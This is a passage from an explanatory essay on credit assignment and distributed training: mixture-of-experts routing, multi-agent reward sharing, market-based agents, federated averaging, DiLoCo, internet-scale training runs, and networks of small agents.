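Suppose the gate gives two experts equal shares, and their errors are 1 and 3. If the loss were the average of their squared errors, gradient descent would adjust the worse expert's output three times as much as the better one's. With the loss above, the better expert accounts for 98% of the sum in brackets, and gradient descent adjusts its output about 18 times as much as the other's. The gate also shifts towards the better expert, so an expert that starts out slightly better on some cases comes to specialise in them.

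In a task that involved classifying four vowels spoken by 75 people, mixtures of four or eight experts needed about 1,100 passes through the training data, while ordinary networks with similar numbers of parameters needed 2,200 to 2,400. All of them classified 90% of the test vowels correctly. By the end of every run, the gate was using only two or three of the experts.

That did no harm on such a small task. It matters more in today's sparse language models, which contain far more experts and run only a few of them for each token. The experts are subnetworks inside the model's layers, and each layer that has them follows the same steps:

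1. The router scores every expert for the current token.
2. It keeps the *k* highest scores (top-*k* selection). The other experts don't run, so they cost almost no computation.
3. It turns the *k* scores into weights that add up to one, using the same formula as above.
4. The layer adds the weighted outputs of the chosen experts to its representation of the token.

If four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and −1 and *k* = 2, the first two run, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) reports that the router in the language model Kimi K2 chooses 8 of 384 experts. Each token therefore uses about 33 billion of the model's 1.04 trillion parameters.

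Left alone, a router tends to collapse onto a few experts. The chosen experts learn from the token and the others don't, so the favourites improve and the router picks them even more often. The standard remedy adds a penalty to the training loss:

N × (f₁P₁ + … + f_N P_N)

Here *f*ᵢ is the fraction of tokens that expert *i* receives and *P*ᵢ is the average probability that the router gives it. With four equally used experts, the penalty is 1. If one expert gets 70% of the tokens and probability and the others get 10% each, the penalty is 2.08. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) warns that the penalty does nothing if its weight is too low and can pull the model away from its main task if it is too high.

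*Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) describes another remedy, which adds a bias to each expert's score when the router selects experts. After each batch, the training program lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises the bias of underused ones. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) combines these biases with a slight balancing penalty. In the model's first few layers, a fixed formula, rather than a learned router, assigns each token to experts by its identity number. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also combines biases with a penalty, but reports that routing can still become unstable late in large training runs. Its engineers suspected that the bias adjustments were too large by then, so they made the adjustments shrink over time.

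The network is still one model trained on one loss, however the router balances its experts, and the gradient of that loss assigns credit to the router and the active experts together. The experts in the 1991 design compete only because the shared loss rewards specialisation. *Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) removes the central router and lets experts activate themselves, but it still adds its balancing terms to one training objective.

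### Credit without a gradient

A gradient can assign credit only if the loss depends smoothly on what every member does. It doesn't when agents search the web or play a game and get a reward at the end. The usual alternative is reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if a high reward follows them. With several agents, someone has to decide what reward each one should learn from.

Rewarding only the agent whose answer was used gives agents the wrong incentive. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) gives an example in which a router uses agent A's answer 80% of the time and agent B's the other 20%. A correct answer earns a reward of 1.

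| Who is correct | Average pay to A if only the chosen agent is paid | What having A in the group adds |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.8 | 0 |
| Only A | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Only B | 0 | −0.8 |

When both are correct, A adds nothing, because B would have answered correctly anyway, but A still gets 0.8. Ben-Gal and Tong proved that this rule trains each agent to maximise its own reward from being chosen, which can conflict with the group's reward. Giving every agent the full group reward creates the right incentive on average, but it is noisy, since each agent's reward also depends on chance variation in the other agents' results.

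Subtracting a baseline that doesn't depend on the agent's own answer can reduce the noise without changing the incentive. In an experiment on school maths problems, nine agents learned faster with a signal of this kind than with shared reward, but with three agents there was no clear difference. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) estimated each agent's contribution by comparing the results with and without that agent. This often helped pairs of agents, but the gains varied between models and data sets.

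Ben-Gal and Tong proved that one fixed number per agent can account for every possible group only if the agents never interact. For example, a cook and a driver can deliver pizzas together, but neither can do it alone. Each is therefore worth zero alone, and the sum of those values is less than what the pair is worth.

### Paying for the right to act

Credit must also reach actions that happened long before the reward. *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm* (Holland, 1985) proposed doing this with payments between simple rules of the form "if this condition holds, do that". Each rule has a strength, which works like a bank balance. When several rules fit the situation, each bids a fraction of its strength, and more specific rules bid a larger fraction. The highest bidders act and pay their bids to the rules that set up the situation.

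Suppose rules A and B each have a strength of 100 and bid a tenth of their strength. A's action lets B act, and B's action brings a reward of 50. On the first run, A gives 10 to an earlier rule and receives 10 from B, so its strength stays at 100. B gives 10 to A and receives the reward of 50, so its strength rises to 140. On the second run, B bids 14, and A has a net gain of 4. Credit therefore takes about *n* runs to reach a rule that acts *n* steps before the reward. Holland suggested that a general rule such as "going home", active throughout a plan, could shorten this delay by linking the first step directly to the reward.

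In Holland's scheme, all the rules that are active when a reward arrives share it equally. Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, pointed out that a rule can then profit by being active at the right moment, even if it does harm. Their remedy was the Hayek machine, which Baum had introduced in 1996 and which takes its name from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Its agents are small computer programs that buy and sell the entire simulated world:

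1. Each agent estimates the value of the state that its action would produce, and bids that amount or all its money, whichever is less.
2. The highest bidder pays the previous owner and becomes the only agent allowed to act.
3. It keeps any reward, and then receives the next winner's bid.
4. Rich agents create mutated copies of themselves, and the system deletes agents whose money falls below their starting capital.

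An agent that bids too much loses money, and one that bids too little rarely gets to act. Payments between agents neither create nor destroy money. So if the other agents make only profitable deals, a new agent can profit only by increasing what the group earns from the world.

Baum and Durdanovic tested the machine on a puzzle in which it had to copy a stack of coloured blocks by moving one block at a time, with a reward only at the end. The machine learned to solve nearly all puzzles with 200-block stacks, while other learning methods managed at most 8 blocks. Some versions of the machine had a hand-written function that counted correctly placed blocks, but the best rival method needed that function too. When the experimenters chose winners at random in proportion to their bids, the machine never solved puzzles with more than 6 blocks. If a rule change let agents create money, they learned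 to do that instead of solving puzzles.

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to language-model agents. All the agents ran on one frozen model and differed only in their prompts, and each agent's bid never changed. On a maths test, the best run raised accuracy from 15.9% to 57.0%, compared with 51.9% for a single agent without restrictions. But the average run reached only 43.9%, so the single agent would usually have done better. On financial questions, removing the auctions lowered average accuracy from 52.5% to 48.0%, while removing the step that replaced failed agents with revised versions lowered it to 26.0%. Most of the benefit there seems to have come from revising the prompts.

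### Training agents to bid

Market-based post-training changes the models' parameters as well. In *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave each of three agents its own copy of a small pretrained model and trained them to act and to bid. At each turn, every agent bids 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. The highest bidder acts, with ties broken at random. If all the agents bid zero, the group skips the turn.

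The winning bid is also the share of the turn's value that the winner passes back to the agent that acted before it. If *r*ₜ is the reward at turn *t* and *b*ₜ the winning bid, then

vₜ = rₜ + bₜ₊₁vₜ₊₁

creditₜ = (1 − bₜ)vₜ

The value after the last turn is zero, so the calculation works backwards from there. Here is an example with three turns from the video game Minecraft. The rewards follow the experiment's scale, and the bids are invented.

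| Turn | Action | Reward | Bid | Value | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Smith crafts a wooden pickaxe | 8 | 0.8 | 8 + 0.4 × 28 = 19.2 | 0.2 × 19.2 = 3.84 |
| 2 | Miner digs out three stones | 12 | 0.4 | 12 + 0.8 × 20 = 28 | 0.6 × 28 = 16.8 |
| 3 | Smith crafts a stone pickaxe | 20 | 0.8 | 20 | 0.2 × 20 = 4 |

The Miner gets more than its own reward of 12 because its stones made the second pickaxe possible. The 15.36 that the Smith passes back at turn 1 disappears, since no agent acted earlier. Each agent then becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned it more credit than its average.

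The agents learn to bid by a different method. The training program returns to a turn where at least two agents wanted to act, and resamples the winner's bid until it is low enough for the runner-up to win. It plays this alternative to the end, compares the total rewards, and trains the original winner to prefer the bid that led to the better result. The system is less of a market than the Hayek machine, because no agent accumulates money or goes bankrupt, and bids are judged by what the group earns rather than by what the bidder keeps. This method requires an environment that the program can rewind, which rules out training on irreversible actions in the real world.

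Xu and colleagues compared the three agents with a single model of the same type, trained with the same amount of computation:

| Test | Single model | Three bidding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Minecraft crafting, reward out of 140 | 20.3 | 41.5 |
| Robot navigation, reward | 0.52 | 1.23 |
| Research questions answered correctly | 9% | 21% |

The tests used 32 new Minecraft worlds, 88 new navigation routes and 50 new questions. The differences are large, but the budgets match only in training. The group has three times as many parameters, and all three agents calculate a bid at every turn, so it takes more compute to run. The reported margins of error cover variation between test cases but not between training runs.

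The bidding agents also did better when training continued on two new crafting tasks, reaching rewards of about 35 and 38, against 17 and 19 for the single model. Xu and colleagues describe this as faster adaptation, but the agents were already about twice as good at crafting when the new training began, so some of the gap may reflect that head start.

To test what happens when agents become unavailable, Xu and colleagues used up to four copies of each agent. With a 90% chance of dropout, twelve agents still averaged a reward of about 33, compared with 19 for three. Redundancy could explain much of this difference, because if agents drop out independently at each turn, at least one of twelve is available 72% of the time, compared with 27% for three.

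### What the bidding contributes

The group had some advantages in the experiment that were unrelated to bidding. Xu and colleagues chose the three roles by hand and enforced them, so in Minecraft, for example, only the Smith could craft. The single model had to learn when to use every kind of action. It was also small, with about 4 billion parameters in the Minecraft test. Both the single model and the agents learned their actions through REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning method from 1992, but a stronger method might have helped the single model more.

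Two further Minecraft experiments kept the roles and changed the bidding. When the agents took turns throughout training, they reached a reward of about 15, below the single model's 20, so dividing the work into roles wasn't enough to match it. But taking turns is a weak alternative to bidding, because it gives the Logger every third turn even when the group has no use for wood. The result shows that choosing an agent to suit the situation matters, but a trained router might choose as well as bidding does.

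In the other experiment, the agents still bid for turns, but random numbers replaced their bids in the credit equations. The reward was about 31, compared with 42 for the full method, so the group kept about half of its lead over the single model without meaningful credit shares. The other half may overstate the value of learned shares, since random ones also add noise to training. Giving every agent the same fixed share would have been a cleaner comparison.

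Learning to act and learning to bid also helped each other. Before this training, the group's reward was 15.4. Trained bidding with untrained actions scored 21.5, and trained actions with untrained bidding scored 27.2. Trained bidding with trained actions scored 41.5, a larger gain than the other two combined. During training, the Logger's share of turns near the end of an episode fell from about 80% to 45%, while the Miner's rose from about 10% to 40%.

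## How can learners on separate machines train one model?

The bidding agents each kept their own parameters and specialised, but learners on separate machines can instead repeatedly merge what they learn into one shared model. This is useful when the data can't leave the phones or hospitals that hold it, or when nobody has enough hardware in one place.

The main obstacle is communication. If the machines average their gradients after every step, they take the same steps as one machine with all the data, but each time they have to exchange one number per parameter. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that this method would take 5,000 years to train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, over home connections that upload 60 megabits a second.

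Most practical methods therefore communicate less often, or send less each time, and try to lose as little accuracy as possible. They spread one optimisation over many machines and succeed if they match the model a single data centre would have produced, whereas an ensemble is supposed to beat its members.

### Federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, designed federated averaging for phones, which hold private messages and photos and typically take part only while charging on wi-fi. Each round has four steps:

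1. A server sends the current parameters to a random selection of phones, called clients.
2. Each client trains its copy on its own data, usually for many steps of gradient descent.
3. The clients send their new parameters back.
4. The server averages them, giving each client a weight in proportion to its number of training examples. The next round starts from this average.

Suppose two branches of the pizza shop share the model that multiplies distance by *w*. The city branch has records of 300 deliveries, each of 1 kilometre and 4 minutes. The hill branch has 100, each of 2 kilometres and 16 minutes. Each branch starts at *w* = 3 and takes two local steps with a step size of 0.05.

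| | City branch | Hill branch |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the round | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| After one local step | 3.10 | 5.00 |
| After two local steps | 3.19 | 6.20 |
| Weight in the average | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The new shared value is 0.75 × 3.19 + 0.25 × 6.20 = 3.94. Both branches start the next round from this value, without having exchanged any records.

In McMahan and colleagues' experiments, local training took 10 to 100 times fewer communication rounds than averaging after every step. Keeping the data on the phone doesn't guarantee privacy, because for some simple text models the gradient shows exactly which words the user typed.

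### How different data pull clients apart

The city branch's records fit *w* = 4 perfectly and the hill branch's fit *w* = 8, so local training moves the two copies towards different values. The best single value for all 400 deliveries is 6.29. The branches reach it if they average after every step, but with longer local training they settle further away:

| Local steps per round | Final value of *w* | Mean squared error, all deliveries |
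|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.29 | 6.9 |
| 5 | 5.72 | 7.4 |
| 20 | 5.10 | 9.3 |
| Until neither branch can improve | 5.00 | 9.8 |

The hill branch's deliveries are longer, so the same error in *w* produces a larger loss and steeper gradients there. With one local step, this gives the hill branch more influence on the average. If the branches take unlimited steps, each reaches the value of *w* that minimises its own loss, and its influence on the average depends only on how many records it has.

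Smaller steps reduce the problem. With a step size of 0.005, taking five local steps per round leads to 6.23 but needs many more rounds. If both branches had the same mix of deliveries, they would favour the same value and there would be no gap.

### Averaging only with neighbours

A central server can become a bottleneck, and every client has to trust whoever runs it. In gossip methods, each member averages its parameters only with those of a few neighbours. Decentralised gradient descent combines this with training:

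θᵢ ← (weighted average of the parameters of member *i* and its neighbours) − η∇Lᵢ(θᵢ)

How fast the members agree depends on how well the network is connected. Leave out the training for a moment, and suppose *N* members stand in a ring, each repeatedly replacing its number with the average of its own and its two neighbours'. The most persistent differences then shrink each round by a factor of

1/3 + (2/3) cos(2π/*N*)

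For ten members the factor is 0.873, and for a hundred it is 0.9987.

| Network | Rounds to cut disagreement to a tenth |
|---|---|
| Ring of 10 | 17 |
| Ring of 100 | about 1,750 |
| 10 or 100 members, paired at random each round | 6 or 7, on average |
| Everyone connected to everyone | 1 (full agreement) |

A ring with ten times as many members needs about a hundred times as many rounds. Random pairing is much faster because a number can cross the whole group in a few exchanges, although each member still contacts only one other per round.

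During training, each learner's gradient step makes its copy of the model differ from the others, and averaging brings the copies closer again. A poorly connected network needs smaller training steps, or several rounds of averaging per step, to keep the copies close. McMahan and colleagues considered these methods poorly suited to very large numbers of phones with limited communication.

### Swarm Learning in hospitals

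Hospitals often can't pool their patients' records, and may not want another organisation to control the training. In *Swarm Learning for decentralized and confidential clinical machine learning*, Warnat-Herresthal, Schultze and colleagues (2021) proposed a system without a permanent central server. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own records. At intervals, the hospitals merge the copies' parameters and continue training from the result.

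Some machine still has to do the merging. In *Federated Analysis for Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing*, the members elect one of themselves as the server, and the role passes between them during training. A blockchain, a shared record that no single member controls, handles admission, elections and merging.

Warnat-Herresthal and colleagues trained classifiers for COVID-19, tuberculosis, leukaemia and lung disease. *Privacy-preserving decentralized learning methods for biomedical applications* points out that they simulated the network by dividing data sets among several nodes. This is a reasonable test of the learning method but a weaker test of whether real hospitals with different equipment and record-keeping can run it together.

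Later users have kept the basic procedure. *SwarmMAP*, which identifies cell types from genetic data, averaged the parameters of three peers with weights based on the sizes of their data sets, much as in federated averaging. It is less clear when a network should admit another hospital. Mantovani, Scaglia and colleagues (2026), in *Swarm Learning And Clinical Data*, wrote that no study had quantified the effect of an outside centre joining. A hospital with unusual patients might supply cases that the others lack, or it might pull the average away from the others, as the hill branch did.

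"Swarm" here refers to who controls the training. The particles in a particle swarm hold different candidate solutions and move towards the best ones found, even when those candidates are sets of model weights. The hospitals instead hold copies of one model and average them all. Some authors have also used "swarm learning" for particle swarms.

### DiLoCo's two optimisers

The best-known descendant of federated averaging for language models is DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication"). Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) designed it for groups of machines with fast internal connections but slow connections to one another. Each group, or worker, trains its own copy of the model with an inner optimiser. After a few hundred steps, an outer optimiser combines the copies.

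The inner optimiser is AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter. The outer optimiser treats the workers' average movement as if it were a gradient. If θ is the last shared set of parameters and θₘ is worker *m*'s copy after local training, then

Δ = average of (θ − θₘ)

v ← 0.9v + Δ

θ ← θ − η(Δ + 0.9v)

The number *v* is the momentum, a fading sum of past movements. If the workers keep moving in the same direction, the momentum builds up and the shared model moves further each round. In the pizza example, the first round moved *w* from 3 to 3.94, so Δ = −0.94. Starting with no momentum and an outer step size of 0.7, this outer optimiser would instead move *w* to 3 + 0.7 × (0.94 + 0.85) = 4.25.

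Several other methods are special cases of this one. Without momentum, and with an outer step size of 1, the outer optimiser produces a plain average of the workers' copies, as in federated averaging. With plain gradient descent and an exchange after every step, the method becomes ordinary data-parallel training, in which the machines split each batch of data and average their gradients.

Machines save time by training for many steps between exchanges. Suppose a model has a billion 16-bit parameters, each training step takes one second, and the upload speed is 60 megabits a second. Uploading the parameters takes about 267 seconds. A machine that uploads after every step spends less than 0.4% of its time computing, while one that uploads after every 500 steps spends about 65% of its time computing, even if it does nothing during the upload.

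Douillard and colleagues used DiLoCo to train a model with 150 million parameters on eight workers. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the tokens that come next. DiLoCo reached 15.02, compared with 15.30 for data-parallel training on the same amount of data and computation, and communicated 500 times less. Making all the updates one after another gave 14.72 but takes eight times as long.

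The workers in this test had text on different topics, yet they did about as well as workers with random shares of the data, which reached a perplexity of 15.08. The pizza branches had to fit two incompatible patterns with one parameter, whereas a large network can probably learn several topics without losing any of them. Averaging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 made the model slightly worse, raising perplexity by 2.9%.

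### Does the match hold at larger scales?

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, compared DiLoCo with data-parallel training across a range of model sizes, tuning both methods and giving them equal numbers of tokens. The table shows how much higher or lower DiLoCo's loss was on new text, depending on how many copies of the model it trained:

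| Parameters | 1 copy | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

The penalty shrinks as models grow, and DiLoCo with two copies beat data-parallel training at 2.4 billion parameters. Charles and colleagues predicted that DiLoCo would also beat it at 4 and 10 billion parameters, and it did when they trained models of those sizes.

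DiLoCo does best with a single copy. Its advantage therefore comes from the outer optimiser, and dividing the work among more copies always reduces performance. At the largest model size in the table, eight copies had a 1.5% higher loss than one. Epoch AI estimates that going from one copy to eight is like losing a third of the training computation. If the trend continued, 10,000 copies would need about six times as much computation as centralised training, though this extrapolates far beyond eight.

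Theory also gives a reason to expect a cost. Woodworth (2021), in *The Min-Max Complexity of Distributed Stochastic Convex Optimization with Intermittent Communication*, studied *M* machines that communicate in *R* rounds and each compute *K* gradients per round. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the smallest error that any method can guarantee is

βB²/(KR)² + σB/√(MKR) + the smaller of βB²/R² and σB/√(KR)

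Here β measures how quickly the gradient can change, B is the distance from the starting point to the solution, and σ measures the noise in each gradient. The first term is the error from taking only *KR* steps in sequence. The second is the error from the noise left after averaging all *MKR* gradients. The third is the error from communicating only *R* times, and it doesn't depend on the number of machines.

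If β, B and σ are all 1, with 500 gradients per round and 100 rounds, then with eight machines the second term is 0.0016 and the third is 0.0001. Noise is the main problem, so more machines would help. With 10,000 machines, the second term drops to 0.00004 while the third is still 0.0001. More machines would not reduce the third term, but doubling the number of rounds would cut it to a quarter.

Two simple strategies are enough to reach this limit. In one, all the machines measure the gradient at the same point in each round, then take one accurate step together. In the other, a single machine takes *KR* noisy steps while the rest do nothing. In the worst case, training many copies locally and averaging them cannot beat the better of these two. The result covers only convex losses and machines that draw from the same data. Neural networks have non-convex losses, and in practice local training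 works much better on them than one might expect from this worst case.

### Training language models across sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two uses of these methods. A large company can connect its own data centres, or a community of volunteers can train a model over the internet without central control.

In ordinary data-parallel training, one broken chip can stop all the others. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues at Google (2026) let eight copies of a model train at their own pace and send pieces of their parameters to a central program, which merges whatever has arrived. They simulated 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year on average, or one failure every 26 seconds across the system. The chips did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for data-parallel training that could continue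 with fewer chips after a failure. Average scores on text tests were almost identical, at 69.8 and 69.7.

Some waiting is still worthwhile. In a test with chips of different speeds, the average text score was 54.4 when the program waited for all eight copies and 51.4 when it merged as soon as one reported. Waiting briefly for the others after the first reported raised the score to 55.3 without leaving any chips idle.

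Two runs in 2026 show different ways to train over the internet. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such run as of March 2026. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports training a smaller model, Pluralis-8B, mostly on consumer graphics cards (GPUs).

| | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 72 billion | 8.6 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 500 billion |
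| Participants | At least 70, about 17 per round | 330 machines |
| What each participant held | The whole model, on eight or more data-centre GPUs | One of seven slices of the model |
| Main saving in communication | Rare, compressed updates | Compressed signals between slices |
| Efficiency | Computing 94.5% of the time | 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as a data centre |

Covenant-72B's efficiency figure counts only the time lost to communication, while Pluralis-8B's compares output with that of a data-centre system.

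Covenant-72B's participants exchanged updates every 30 steps. They divided the numbers in each update into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest in each block, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. Each block therefore took 896 bits instead of 131,072 at full precision, a 146-fold reduction. Each participant saved what it hadn't sent and added most of it to its next update, so small but persistent changes were eventually sent. The compression and the 30-step interval together cut communication by a factor of more than 4,000 compared with sending full gradients after every step.

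Participants in Pluralis-8B didn't need enough memory for the whole model, because it was split into seven slices and each machine held one. Each batch of text passed through one machine per slice, and machines with the same slice averaged a small part of their parameters in the background. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times over 40 days. The run was partly centralised, since Pluralis operated the service that admitted new machines and assigned them to slices.

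The evidence on quality is better for the smaller model, Pluralis-8B, because its training loss was compared with that of a centralised reference run and stayed close to it. Covenant-72B has no such reference run, so Lidin and colleagues compared it with two centrally trained models of similar size. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it scored 67.1%, against 65.5% for LLM360 K2 and 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6%, against 82.9% for K2 and 84.3% for LLaMA-2-70B. The other two models were trained on more tokens, but all three learned from different data, and LLaMA-2-70B dates from 2023. The scores show that training over the internet can produce a competent large model, but not how much quality is lost by training this way.

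These runs are also small compared with those of leading companies. At the commonly assumed six operations per parameter per token, training Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10²³ operations. Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet runs up to December 2025 were in the same range, about 1,000 times smaller than those for leading models such as Grok 4. The computation used in internet runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for leading models. Epoch AI still doubted that internet runs would catch up this decade, mainly because volunteers would struggle to gather enough hardware.

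### Merging networks that trained apart

Machines can average their parameters every 500 steps, but whether they can train separately and average only once, at the end, depends largely on their starting parameters. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small digit-recognition networks, giving each network in a pair 600 different examples. The average of the two networks had a much lower loss over the full training set than either network when both started from the same random parameters, but a much higher loss than either when they started from different ones.

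One reason averaging can fail is that two networks can store the same skill in different places. Similarly, the product *ab* is 4 both when *a* = 4, *b* = 1 and when *a* = 1, *b* = 4, but averaging the two pairs gives *a* = *b* = 2.5 and a product of 6.25. A shared starting point makes matching parts more likely to stay in the same places, though networks can still move too far apart if they train separately for long enough.

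Model soups, which Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues introduced in 2022, use this. An engineer fine-tunes one pretrained model many times with different settings and averages the resulting weights. In the "greedy" version, the engineer adds the models one by one, starting with the most accurate, and keeps each only if it improves the averaged model on held-out data. Running a soup takes no more compute than running one model, whereas an ensemble has to run every member. DiLoCo also produces a soup if the learners exchange updates only once, at the end, and it uses no momentum.

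Separately trained networks can also be joined without averaging them. *FlexOlmo* (2025) starts with a public model of 7 billion parameters. Each data owner trains a copy on 50 billion tokens of its own text, without sharing that text. The copies then become experts in a mixture-of-experts network, where a router chooses which experts process each token. The largest test used one public data set and seven simulated private ones, and the router chose four of the eight experts for each token. The combined model had 37 billion parameters and used 20 billion of them per token, almost three times as many as the public model, so a higher score than the public model's wouldn't by itself show that joining experts is efficient.

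FlexOlmo is also a partial exception, since these methods usually spread one optimisation over many machines. After the shared start, each owner runs a separate optimisation, and the experts are combined only afterwards. An optional last stage trains the router on 5 billion tokens, about 1% of the 400 billion used to train the experts.

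## Do networks of small agents adapt faster than one large model?

Federated averaging and DiLoCo spread the training of one model over many machines. Samadi and Schuppert, whose oxygen forecasts recovered quickly after a change, would rather replace the single model. They argued in October 2025 that large models trained as a whole have a basic weakness in changing environments such as intensive care, and that networks of small agents can avoid it. Their argument has four steps:

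1. A system with many variables has far more possible states than anyone can collect data on.
2. After the system changes, a model has to make predictions about states unlike those in its data, which requires extrapolation.
3. Small agents that each match a known part of the system need less data, because each deals with only a few variables.
4. A group of *m* diverse members that observe different situations and share what they learn might cut the learning time from *T* to *T*/*m*.

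They accept that such a group's results would be harder to reproduce in detail, and that the group must also learn how its parts connect if nobody knows this in advance.

### Sparse data and extrapolation

Data become sparse quickly as variables are added. If 13 variables can each take ten values, they have 10 trillion combinations, and a reading every minute for 12 hours covers at most 720 of them. It helps if similar cases have similar answers, but often not enough. If a learner knows only that a function of *d* variables is twice differentiable, the best squared error it can guarantee from *N* examples shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−4/(4 + d)).

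| Number of variables | Data needed to halve the squared error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 times as much |
| 4 | 4 times |
| 13 | 19 times |
| 20 | 64 times |

The argument that extrapolation leads to failure is weaker. Under a common definition, a new case is interpolation if it lies inside the convex hull of the training cases, which for two variables is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) showed that with more than about 100 dimensions, new cases almost never lie inside the hull. For points spread evenly through a 100-dimensional ball, interpolation would become likely only with roughly 2⁵⁰/100, or 11 trillion, training cases.

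Samadi and Schuppert cite this result, but it weakens their argument. Image classifiers extrapolate in this sense on nearly every picture and still perform well, so Balestriero and colleagues concluded that extrapolation is a poor guide to how well a model will perform. *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022) objects that images lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions, and that networks may be interpolating along it. On either view, large models handle most new cases.

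A change in the system can also cause errors without extrapolation. If a patient's lungs stiffen, the same ventilator settings get less oxygen into the blood, so the old model is wrong even about settings that appear often in its data.

### What Kolmogorov, Arnold and Vitushkin proved

The case for small agents rests partly on a theorem that Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved in the 1950s. Any continuous function of *n* variables, on a bounded range, can be built from addition and functions of one variable:

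f(x₁, …, xₙ) = sum over *q* from 1 to 2*n* + 1 of Φ_q(φ_q1(x₁) + … + φ_qn(xₙ))

Multiplying two variables, for example, takes only sums and squares, since *xy* = [(*x* + *y*)² − (*x* − *y*)²]/4. The theorem seems to imply that a fixed network of tiny parts can represent anything. But *The Kolmogorov-Arnold representation theorem revisited* (Schmidt-Hieber, 2020) explains that the outer functions Φ can vary wildly even when *f* is smooth, which makes them hard to learn from data.

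Anatoli Vitushkin showed that smooth parts cannot do the whole job. Suppose the target function has *n* variables and *k* continuous derivatives, while each part has *n*′ variables and *k*′ derivatives. No fixed, finite network of such parts can represent every target of this kind if

k′/n′ > k/n

Targets with 12 variables and three derivatives, for example, have a ratio *k*/*n* of 0.25. Parts with four variables and three derivatives have a ratio of 0.75, so they can't represent some of these targets. To represent them all, the four-variable parts could have only one derivative.

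Samadi and Schuppert treat this limit as an advantage. A network that can represent only some functions can learn from less data because there are fewer candidates to rule out, provided that the true function is one of them. Suppose the pizza shop's delivery time is kitchen time, which depends on the queue and the toppings, plus driving time, which depends on distance and traffic. With ten levels per variable, one table for all four variables has 10,000 entries, while separate tables for kitchen time and driving time have 200 in total. But if the cooks rush orders that have far to go, kitchen time also depends on distance, and the two tables will be inaccurate however much data the shop collects.

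Their own group demonstrated this kind of failure in *Smooth Kolmogorov Arnold networks enabling structural knowledge representation* (Samadi, Müller and Schuppert, 2024). They linked three boosted-tree models. One received *x*₁ and *x*₂, another received *y*₁ and *y*₂, and a third combined their outputs. Training worked for the target *x*₁²*x*₂ + *y*₁*y*₂², where each term uses only one pair of inputs. It failed for *x*₁*y*₁*y*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂*y*₂, where the final model needs both *x*₁ and *x*₁*x*₂ but receives only one number from the model that handles *x*₁ and *x*₂. The foraging swarm that kept spreading out after its reward changed had a similar problem, because its built-in rule no longer suited the task.

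### Does the structure have to be built from small agents?

A learner needs less data when its structure matches the target's. *On the Rate of Convergence of Kolmogorov-Arnold Network Regression Estimators* (2025) reports an experiment on targets that were sums of one-variable functions. A learner built for such sums needed only about twice as much data to halve its error, whether there were 5 variables or 20. A nearest-neighbour method, which does not use this structure, hardly improved with more data when there were 20 variables.

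That learner was a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN), a neural network with adjustable one-variable functions on its connections. In *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Ni, Guo and colleagues (2026) proved that the number of parameters a standard KAN needs still grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions if the target can be any smooth function. In their training experiments, KANs had a strong advantage over ordinary networks when each nonlinear piece of the target used only one input. That advantage could shrink sharply when pieces mixed several inputs, and ordinary networks often did better when resources were limited. A patient's lungs, heart and ventilator interact strongly, so the patient probably resembles the mixed case more closely.

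A large network may also be able to exploit the structure without having it built in. In *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks*, Huang, Rosasco and colleagues (2026) proved that when a target is made of parts that each depend on few variables, the amount of data a network needs depends on the number of inputs to each part rather than to the entire system. The result covers overparameterised networks if the overall size of their weights is limited.

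In *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024) argue that, in theory, a monolithic network needs exponentially more data as a task's dimensions increase, while a modular network on a matching modular task does not. This conflicts less than it seems to with the result from Huang and colleagues. Boopathy and colleagues modelled networks as linear functions of their parameters, which leaves little room for a large network to discover structure. Huang and colleagues showed that suitable networks can learn from less data, but not that ordinary training will find them. Modules don't find the structure automatically either, and Boopathy and colleagues needed a special learning rule to align theirs with the parts of the task.

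### When only one part changes

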